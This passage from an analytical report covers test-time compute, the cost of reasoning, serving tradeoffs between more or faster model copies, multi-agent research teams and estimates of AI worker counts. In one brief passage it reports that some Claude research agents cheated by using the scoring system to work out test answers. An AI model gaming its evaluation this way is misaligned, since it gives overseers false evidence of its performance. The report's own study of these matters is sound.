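They also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, holding the total compute for training and use equal. The small model's inference compute then depended on how heavily it would be used. If it would write only 0.16 times as many tokens as it had seen in training, the compute saved on training would let it use about 258 times its normal inference compute. If it would write 22 times as many, it could use only about 16 times. Extra test-time compute generally worked better on easier problems or with light use, and the larger model did better on hard problems or with heavy use. On the hardest problems, extra test-time compute helped very little.

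Hasan and colleagues offer an explanation for why the best split varies. They treat a proof as two jobs: finding a workable strategy and then carrying it out. They measure a run in blocks of 200,000 output tokens. In each block, a model that has no strategy yet finds one with probability *α*. Once it has one, *ε*(*n*) is the probability that it completes the proof within *n* blocks, counting the block in which it found the strategy. The chance of solving the problem in a run of *K* blocks is then:

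*s*(*K*) = Σ *α*(1 − *α*)^(*k*−1) × *ε*(*K* − *k* + 1), summed over *k* from 1 to *K*

The table applies this formula to a budget of eight blocks, with *α* at 30%. The column for eight short runs assumes a perfect verifier.

| What happens once the model has a strategy | Eight runs of one block | One run of eight blocks |
|---|---|---|
| It always finishes within one block | 94% | 94% |
| Its chance of finishing is 25% within one block, 50% within two, 75% within three and 100% within four | 46% | 89% |
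| It finishes within one block half the time, and otherwise never | 73% | 47% |

If the model can finish quickly, it makes no difference how compute is split between longer runs and more attempts. If it needs time to work out the details, short runs end before good strategies can succeed. If it tends to get stuck on a strategy it can't complete, fresh starts let it try a different one.

To test the theory, Hasan and colleagues gave four models 57 olympiad-level problems, with three runs per problem. In some runs, they supplied a working strategy in 25 words or fewer. With that help, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of its 171 proofs within one block and 168 within eight, so under the theory the split should matter little for it. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 within one block and 153 within eight, so many of its proofs needed the extra length. Accounting for this reduced the typical error in forecasts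 of Opus's long runs from 7.2 solved runs to 2.9.

The theory's predictions were less accurate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. It predicted that Muse would solve 78.5 of 171 trials with four runs of two blocks each, but Muse solved 93. With two runs of four blocks each, Muse solved 77. One possible reason is overconfidence. Of Muse's 171 eight-block runs without a hint, 38 stopped early because the model could find no gap in its proof, although none of its proofs had passed.

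McFadyen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison across subjects. They took the highest token limit for each benchmark and asked how many problems the models would solve if they spent it on one run or divided it equally among ten:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
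| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

The scores for ten runs measure coverage, so a lab would need a verifier to achieve them. That is a serious obstacle on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where splitting the budget helps most but no test suite can identify the best answer. On software tasks, which do come with tests, ten runs add only 3 to 6 points, and only when the total budget reaches millions of tokens. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one.

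Even within one subject, results depend on the method. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that separate attempts with a majority vote beat repeated revision on AIME 2025 for three models. Snell and colleagues had found that revision did slightly better, but they had trained their model to revise. Gu and colleagues' evidence suggests that models explore less when they can see their earlier answers.

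For programming, *Fewer Bits, More Tries* compares eight quick attempts without reasoning to one attempt with it. On MBPP+, a benchmark of basic programming tasks, the quick attempts came within 0.2 points of the reasoned attempt's accuracy while using less than half the time and energy. On HumanEval+, a similar benchmark, the reasoned attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and 1.64 times faster. On LiveCodeBench, the quick attempts were 1.3 points more accurate and took about as long. A lab therefore can't assume that the best split of compute between reasoning and extra attempts on one set of programming tasks will suit another.

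Token counts also don't measure speed. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning gave better accuracy per token on competition mathematics, but that parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. Parallel attempts use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle during decoding, and they can share the stored prompt. This advantage shrinks when the server is busy with other requests.

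A lab can adjust the split between longer reasoning and more attempts while runs are under way. *ParaTempo* (2026) proposes a controller that ends runs once they have settled on an answer and gives the freed compute to runs that are still uncertain. Hasan and colleagues used their theory to decide, after each block, whether to continue a run or restart it. On average, their choices fell 1.5 solved runs short of the best choices in hindsight, compared with 2.1 for always restarting and 4.3 for always continuing. The method was therefore modestly better than always restarting, but it first needed trial runs on the problems.

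### Ord and Denain on the cost of reasoning

If progress depends on ever longer reasoning, each new ability will be expensive to use, and more efficient serving of models may do little more than offset the added cost. Ord argues that this is roughly what is happening.

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet assumed to be its starting point. On hard competition mathematics, accuracy rose by 34 points, of which 6 came from better answers at the same length and 28 from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% of the gain on a mock AIME exam.

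Ord then asked whether more reinforcement learning (RL) could replace longer reasoning. From charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, he estimated that 100 times as much RL raised the model's AIME score from 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much reasoning raised it from 20% to 80%. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in reasoning. Scaling up RL added little to the total cost of training while RL was a tiny share of it, but Ord thought in October 2025 that this period was nearly over. Companies would then have to rely on longer reasoning, which they pay for each time someone uses the model.

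Ord made a related argument about agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). The research group METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly rate. For GPT-5, the rate was about $13 on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. For o3 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, it was $350, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. He warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and possibly several times too high.

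In his reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that new abilities can be expensive at first. But he estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year.

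Denain also doubted the 10,000-fold figure, because Ord had read it off a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and because better RL methods can make the curve much steeper. But he conceded that small models trained on the outputs of large ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be brittle, so measured costs may fall faster than the cost of real work.

Denain's figure for a fixed level of ability is supported by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate the same range of 5- to 10-fold a year, and by Roodman and Emberson, who estimate about 13-fold. Better chips explain only a small part of these gains, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year.

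For the newest abilities, the data seem to fit Ord's account better. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving more problems and solving them more reliably. The newer models used fewer output tokens per solved problem on four of six benchmarks, but not significantly fewer on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. This result is consistent with Denain's example, because McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at high effort, while Denain compares a strong newer model at low effort with a small older one at high effort.

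Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that longer tasks naturally take more compute, just as they take more human time, and that a model therefore relies on costlier inference only if its cost rises relative to a person's. This objection applies to raw spending per task, but Ord's hourly rate already adjusts for task length. The data are the weaker part of his argument about agents, because they cover only a few models and include the doubtful OpenAI prices.

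Ord and Denain largely describe different stages of the same process. Suppose a new ability costs 30 times too much to be worth using. If the cost falls 5-fold a year, it becomes affordable in about two years, and if it falls 10-fold a year, in about a year and a half. For most users, then, the high early price means a delay. But a lab that wants its newest model to do research now has to pay that price. Better serving software will reduce this year's bill, but a cheaper model next year will come too late to do so.

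### When to spend a serving gain on length, attempts or neither

Suppose a lab's serving efficiency doubles, and its model currently solves a given kind of problem with probability *p*. Two attempts at one problem succeed with probability at most 2*p* − *p*², even with a perfect verifier. If the lab instead makes one attempt at each of two equally hard problems, it solves 2*p* problems on average, which is always more. So when a lab has plenty of equally valuable problems, it should usually use the gain to work on more of them rather than to reason longer or make repeated attempts. Longer reasoning is better than working on more problems only if doubling its length more than doubles the success rate. If each doubling adds 9 percentage points, *p* must be below 9%.

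When one problem matters more than the rest, such as a fault holding up a whole project, the lab should compare the success rate at double the reasoning length with 2*p* − *p*², the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds when each has success rate *p*. If doubling the length adds 9 percentage points, two attempts do better when *p* is between 10% and 90%, and longer reasoning does better outside that range. With an unreliable verifier, two attempts do better over a narrower range, and with no way to choose between answers, a second attempt helps little.

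The 9 points are only an illustration, so a lab would have to measure the gain on a sample of its own problems. It can also look at how runs end. If they hit the token limit while still making progress, longer runs are probably the better use of compute. If they settle early on different answers and a reliable test can identify the right one, more attempts are better. If the model keeps returning to the same wrong answer, the lab should move the compute to other work until it has a better model.

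## Running more copies, or faster ones

A lab that uses more efficient inference to get more work done has to choose between running more copies of a model and running each copy faster. More copies usually produce more tokens in total, while faster copies finish a chain of dependent steps sooner. The better choice depends on how much total throughput the lab loses by running copies faster, and on how well many agents can work together on one project.

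### What speed costs

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) worked through two extreme settings. His forecast supplements AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. He imagines a model with 10 trillion weights running on 1,000 inference chips that a leading lab might design for itself. Each chip would have the processing power of 100 H100s, 17.8 terabytes of fast memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second.

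At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 5 terabytes. In the slow setting, each chip holds all the weights. Dean reserves another 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for KV caches. He allows about 25 gigabytes of cache per copy, so a chip can serve 440 copies. To write one token for each copy, the chip reads 16 terabytes of weights and caches, which it can do 45 times a second.

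In the fast setting, ten chips share one set of weights and serve only ten copies. The chips together read 7,200 terabytes per second, and generating one token for every copy requires reading 5.3 terabytes, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens per second.

Both results follow from one formula, which applies to any group of chips that shares a set of weights:

tokens per second per copy = bandwidth ÷ (weights + copies × cache per copy)

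The middle row of the table applies the formula to a setting between Dean's two extremes.

| Setting | Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip serves 440 copies | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Each group of 4 chips serves 300 copies | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| Each group of 10 chips serves 10 copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

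The fast setting runs each copy 30 times as fast as the slow setting but cuts total throughput by a factor of about 15, because the chips write only ten tokens each time they read 5 terabytes of weights. The middle setting runs each copy five times as fast as the slow setting and cuts total throughput by only 13%, because four chips share the reading of one set of weights and still write 300 tokens each time.

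The formula assumes that chips exchange data without delay. Dean makes the same assumption for his fast setting and says he did not fully account for communication between chips. He also counts only memory traffic. In the slow setting, each chip would need about 400 quadrillion operations per second, roughly the most a chip with the power of 100 H100s could do at 4 bits. That leaves no computing capacity for prefill, so the real total would be lower.

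The cache allowance is also much smaller than the model's stated dimensions imply. Dean gives the model 250 layers, a width of 50,000 and an average context of 20,000 tokens. If every layer stored a full key and value for every token, each copy would need 2 × 250 × 50,000 × 20,000 numbers, or 250 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which is ten times what he allows. Without compression, the 1,000 chips could run only 44,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. The fast setting would drop to about 960 tokens per second per copy, and using it would then reduce total throughput by only half.

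Compression on that scale is realistic. Kimi K2.6 needs only about 0.7 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens, though it is a much smaller model. Context length is a bigger concern. At 142,000 tokens, the median request length in the AgentX benchmark, even Dean's compressed cache would grow to about 180 gigabytes per copy, so the slow setting would support about 62,000 copies instead of 440,000.

### The AI 2027 forecast

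Dean used this tradeoff to forecast how many research agents a leading AI company could run in 2027 with 6% of its computing power:

| Quarter of 2027 | Inference chips | Weights in the model | Copies | Tokens per second per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 |
| Second | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 |
| Third | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 |

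The first-quarter figures match the middle setting above, scaled up to 4,000 chips. By the fourth quarter, total output is 3.7 times as high, the company has 2.5 times as many chips, and its model is a fifth the size. Dean describes the even balance between copies and speed as speculation. He expects companies to shift somewhat toward speed in 2028, as additional copies add less.

In his summary, Dean gives rounder figures for the end of 2027, with about 1 million copies each thinking at 500 words per second, or 50 times human speed. The fourth-quarter speed in the table is only about 320 words per second. A million copies at 500 words per second would write about 2.6 times as many tokens as the workforce in the table.

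The forecast also depends on AI abilities advancing as fast as they do in the scenario. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later in its updated *AI Futures Model* (2025) than in its earlier model.

Some other estimates leave out speed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, for example, projects many millions of copies, assuming that efficiency gains go into running more copies instead of faster ones.

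### Why speed matters in research

A researcher often can't choose the next experiment until the last one has finished. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how such steps limit a team. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *N* equally fast copies divide the rest perfectly, then:

speedup = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

The speedup can't exceed 1/*s*, however many copies the lab adds. If 10% of the work is serial (*s* = 0.1), ten copies finish 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast, and the limit is ten times as fast.

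Faster copies also shorten the serial steps, which must happen in order, but not the time an agent spends waiting for something else. Suppose a project takes one agent 100 hours: 20 on serial steps, 60 on work that other agents could share, and 20 waiting for a training run. Ten copies at the same speed would finish in 46 hours (20 + 6 + 20), while one copy running ten times as fast would finish in 28 (2 + 6 + 20). An unlimited number of copies would still need 40 hours, and an infinitely fast agent would still need 20.

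With more chips, a lab can run more experiments at once, but each one won't necessarily finish sooner. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a training run consists partly of computations that can't start until earlier ones finish. Shortening each experiment therefore requires better technology, such as faster chips.

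A lab with many unrelated projects has less reason to pay for faster agents. It can give each project its own agent and keep every chip busy even if each agent works slowly. Speed matters most when the rest of the lab needs one result before it can choose what to do next.

### The parallelization penalty

Amdahl's law assumes that agents divide the parallel part of the work without any waste. Economists' growth models usually allow for waste with a simple rule:

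useful labor = copies^*λ*

The exponent *λ* is below 1, so each extra researcher adds less than the one before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts this rule into an equation for technological progress:

growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

*S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, *β* measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances, and *α* is a constant. If *λ* is 0.75, twice as many researchers do 1.68 times as much useful work (2^0.75), and a hundred times as many do about 32 times as much.

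The rule applies to cheaper inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. At a *λ* of 0.75, a lab that doubles its serving efficiency and uses the whole gain to run more copies gets 68% more useful research labor, not 100% more.

The penalty may grow as a team gets larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a growing population of AI researchers might take the easily divided tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder to share. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland make assumptions roughly equivalent to a *λ* of 0.7 when a lab grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. Under those assumptions, the second increase multiplies the number of researchers by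 50 but useful labor by only 3.2.

They still guess that such a lab would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast, because its AI researchers would also think 50 times as fast as people and match the best human experts. To support this, they imagine a lab that has one week instead of a year, a fifth of the staff and no researchers above today's median. If that lab would make at most a tenth as much progress, they argue, changes in the opposite direction should speed research up by at least a similar factor.

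The comparison fails if labs today are close to the point where extra thinking stops helping. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that they are, but say only experiments or a detailed account of how research works could settle the question.

If the penalty applies to the number of copies but not to their speed, useful labor is speed × copies^*λ*. The table applies this to the three settings for 1,000 chips, with the slow setting as 1:

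| *λ* | 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second | 75,000 copies at 230 | 1,000 copies at 1,350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

The slow setting is best only if *λ* is above about 0.92, and the fast setting is best only if *λ* is below about 0.41. Between those values, a lab does better with moderately fast copies. These thresholds assume a fixed set of projects. A lab that can find a separate, equally useful project for every extra copy avoids the penalty and should maximize its total tokens.

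Trammell thinks even this rule is too generous, because with a fixed *λ* it implies that a lab could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test the improvements in several rounds. He proposes that the available tools for dividing and combining work limit how many researchers can be useful at once.

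AI agents would probably start with a higher ceiling than people. A new copy doesn't need years of training, and it can share code, experiment logs and context with the others. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, after which the ceiling would rise only as coordination tools improved.

### Experiments with agent teams

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five identical agents. Each team had 20 programming subtasks. In the most parallel version, 18 were independent of one another, and in the most serial, 16 depended on one another.

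When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, teams on the most parallel version of the task worked about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent. Under Amdahl's law, a team of five could be up to 3.6 times as fast if 10% of the work is serial. Teams on the most serial version were barely faster than a single agent.

Across all versions, the median speedup was 1.36 when subtasks were assigned and 0.88 when agents chose their own, so a typical self-organized team was slower than one agent. Its members edited the same file at once, overwrote one another's finished work and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

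Self-organized agents also sent more messages, and the number grew with team size. A team of 16 has 120 links if every agent talks to every other, but only 16 if each agent talks only to a separate coordinator. Self-organized teams handled delays better, though, because agents could pick up work that a slow teammate had not finished.

Teams also used more tokens. On the serial tasks, those with assigned subtasks used on average 5.8 times as many as a single agent but worked only 1.13 times as fast. A lab with a fixed amount of compute could have used those tokens to run nearly six single agents on separate projects.

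Mieczkowski and colleagues measured speed, while Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured whether teams do better work. They compared single agents with four kinds of small team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each team the same total number of steps as a single agent. Averaged over all comparisons, teams did 0.3% worse, but the results depended heavily on the task.

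On financial analysis, a coordinator with several helpers scored 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent. The helpers could study news, company filings and operations separately. On a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, a single agent scored 57% and a team of agents that didn't communicate scored 17%. In one example, the single agent needed three steps: look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item. The team split this into separate jobs for different agents, and most of those jobs were unnecessary. On real software faults, all four kinds of team did slightly worse than one agent.

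Using a team of agents tended to hurt results once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explains less than half of the variation in scores. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind today's best.

In June 2025, Anthropic reported a much larger benefit from its multi-agent research system. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divided questions among helpers running Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the system outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests.

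Much of that gain may have come from extra computation. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work* cites Anthropic's figure of 4 times for an ordinary agent. The team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. When Kim and colleagues allowed teams and single agents the same number of steps on a similar test, the best type of team beat a single agent by only 9%. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* says such systems are less effective when tasks depend closely on one another, as in coding.

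*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC, a standard compiler.

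At first, each agent could pick a different failing test and fix it. When the team moved on to compiling Linux, a single huge task, all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC to compile most of the files, chosen at random, so that each agent looked for faults in a different set of remaining files. The agents could then work in parallel again, though they had needed a person to find the solution.

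Generating tokens faster probably would not have shortened the project much. The agents wrote 140 million tokens in two weeks. If all 16 ran throughout, that is only about 7 tokens per second each, far below the speeds in Dean's forecast. Much of their time probably went on reading code and running tests. Carlini did not run one agent alone on the same project for comparison, so we don't know how much time using 16 saved.

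In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

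The agents shared their findings on a forum but still tended to repeat one another's ideas. Without assigned directions, they soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training the model on its own answers. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, the team improved faster and reached a higher final score. Telling copies to work on different things can therefore recover part of the progress lost to duplicated work.

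The team's success did not fully carry over to other settings. One of its best methods gave no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Some agents also cheated, for example by using the scoring system to work out the answers to test questions.

In Anthropic's follow-up, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents worked on ten kinds of undesirable model behavior. They again found effective methods but mostly refined known ones. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique.

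Copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things and favor the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A copy asked to check another copy's work may therefore miss its errors, just as repeated attempts at one problem can all fail in the same way. Labs could reduce the problem by training agents to think differently from one another.

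The teams that Mieczkowski, Kim, Carlini and Wen studied had at most 16 agents, while Dean's forecast has hundreds of thousands. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but their experiment did not vary team size. Trammell proposes testing the effect of size directly by giving larger and larger groups the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how far better coordination tools can raise that limit.

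## Estimates of how many AI workers the chips could support

Published estimates of how many AI workers a stock of chips could support run from about 100,000 to 8 billion. They all divide the chips' capacity by the capacity one worker uses, but they differ in whose chips they include and what they call a worker. Some count copies of a model, while others count human-equivalent workers, where one worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks AI can do. A copy may do the work of several people or of less than one, so the two kinds of count can't be compared directly.

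### Dividing by the brain's computing power

Some forecasters estimate how much computing power an AI worker would need from how much the human brain uses. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software, which he said may be very hard to create.

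Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an article for Epoch AI, applied this figure to OpenAI. They estimated that the company's inference chips could do about 10^25 operations a day, after allowing for the fact that the chips reach only 5% to 30% of their rated speed. The division is then:

10^25 operations per day ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ÷ 10^15 operations per second ≈ 116,000 brains

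They round this to 100,000. Each brain in this calculation runs 24 hours a day, while a person works perhaps eight, so the same chips could supply about 350,000 eight-hour workdays each day.

The brain method allots each AI worker 10^15 operations per second, far more than one copy of GPT-5 uses at an ordinary speed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations to produce a token, so that much computation would produce between 1,700 and 10,000 tokens per second. The method therefore undercounts the workers available for any job that a model can do at 50 tokens per second. If no existing model can do the job, the brain figure suggests how many workers better software might one day provide, but not when.

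### Reusing the chips that trained the model

Another group of estimates starts from training. A company that has just trained a model owns or rents enough chips to have done so, and it can use them to run the model instead. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running does, because the model also has to work out how to adjust its weights. The compute that trained a model could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model saw in training, whatever the model's size:

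copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time × tokens per second per copy)

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the chips used to train it. He started from a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days and a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight. Together these imply a model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens. The same chips could generate 30 trillion tokens in 115 days, or 3 million per second. At 10 tokens per second each, that is enough for 300,000 copies.

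Davidson then assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data. Under the formula, only the extra data changes the number of copies, which grows tenfold each generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

Others made larger estimates for future systems. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the compute used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, suggested that AI companies' inference chips might support 100 million human-equivalents once AI can do what human professionals do. Later that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that by about 2027 a company could use its training resources to run millions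 of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Taken literally, each million copies would match 10 million to 100 million people working at normal speed.

Aschenbrenner and Davidson disagreed about how much compute each token would take. Davidson expected it to rise with model size, so a 10,000-fold increase in training compute would bring a hundredfold increase in copies. Aschenbrenner thought better algorithms would roughly cancel out the growth in size, as they seemed to have done with GPT-4, which came to cost less per token than GPT-3 had at its release. Then 10,000 times as much compute would run about 10,000 times as many copies.

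Aschenbrenner has been more accurate on this point so far. Davidson's assumptions implied that GPT-5 would need about 10 trillion operations per token, but Denain and colleagues estimate that it needs 0.1 to 0.6 trillion. Models became cheaper to run partly because developers stopped using every weight for every token.

But Davidson's 10 tokens per second was probably too low for a worker. At that speed, a copy writes 36,000 tokens in an hour, whereas Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. An hour of human work therefore took roughly 3 to 28 times as many tokens as his figure implies, although copies also became cheaper than he expected.

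Estimates from training compute have two further weaknesses. They count only arithmetic, although memory usually limits a chip while it writes tokens. They also treat the training chips as the whole supply. A company with a very capable model could rent more chips from cloud providers, because it could earn more from each chip than most other customers could, but it might have to keep some of its own chips for training the next model.

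### Counting the tokens in a working day

Denain and colleagues instead base their main estimate on how many tokens OpenAI's chips were generating per day in 2025 and how many tokens match a day of human work.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, to run models for users. Dividing their 10^25 operations a day by the operations needed per token gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second started from ChatGPT's traffic, which was 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. That growth suggests about 4 billion a day by September. If the average message involves 4,000 tokens and business customers add a quarter to the total, GPT-5 generated about 20 trillion tokens a day.

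A mixture of these approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI points out that Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in a month, or a little over 30 trillion a day. This check is rough, because tokens "processed" may include the text the models read as well as the text they write.

Converting tokens into workdays is harder. People think more than they write, so Denain and colleagues took 380 words per minute as the speed of human thought, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, assuming a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

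Their alternative estimate is based on how many tokens GPT-5 needs to finish a person's work. On METR's software tasks, it used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour a person would need, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. By that measure, 19 trillion tokens equal a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people.

The table applies these conversions to the same 19 trillion tokens, along with the speeds that Aschenbrenner and Davidson used for a human-equivalent worker:

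| What counts as human speed | Tokens per eight-hour day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: 100 tokens per minute of thought | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Denain and colleagues: 380 words per minute of thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Davidson: 10 tokens per second | 288,000 | 66 million |
| METR tasks, at 100,000 tokens per hour | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, at 1 million tokens per hour | 8 million | 2.4 million |

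Denain and colleagues combined the thinking-speed and METR conversions to get a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. They kept both conversions because the number of tokens per hour of work varies so much between tasks. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would think through while translating it.

The METR conversion seems the better guide to research and engineering because it starts from finished work. Thinking speed is how fast words pass through a person's head, but an AI model may need many more or many fewer words than a person to reach the same result.

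Even the worker count based on METR's one-hour tasks may be too high for two-hour tasks. Ord's estimates, described earlier, put GPT-5's cost on two-hour tasks at about $120 for each hour of human work. At $10 per million output tokens, $120 would pay for 12 million tokens, or 96 million per workday. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would then match only about 200,000 workers. This count is probably too low, because some of the $120 would go to the text that agents read and because Ord's prices may be too high.

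Denain and colleagues also say that their estimate is about 500 times as large as the one based on the brain's computing power, but their own figures of 7 million and 100,000 give a ratio of 70. The 500 may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation, since it would fit a total of 50 million workers and the article's abstract mentions "tens of millions". The ratio falls to about 20 if the brain-based estimate is also counted in eight-hour workdays.

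OpenAI's customers were already using the 19 trillion tokens, mostly to chat. OpenAI could have run the estimated 7 million workers only by taking the chips away from those customers.

### Counting sessions on future chips

The newest estimate looks ahead to 2027 and covers the whole world. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarize a longer report by Li, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* Li begins with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. The calculation has two steps:

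chips = memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 ÷ memory per chip

agents = chips × agents that one chip can run at once

The chip total here is given as an equivalent number of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or GB300-equivalents. An agent here is one copy of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

The estimate depends heavily on the model. The range of 30 to 170 million agents given earlier covers the frontier models as a group. Stewart reports that Claude Fable 5 is at the low end, with 30 to 60 million. Li and Bye calculate from serving benchmarks that the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, roughly 30 to 60 times as many as on Fable 5.

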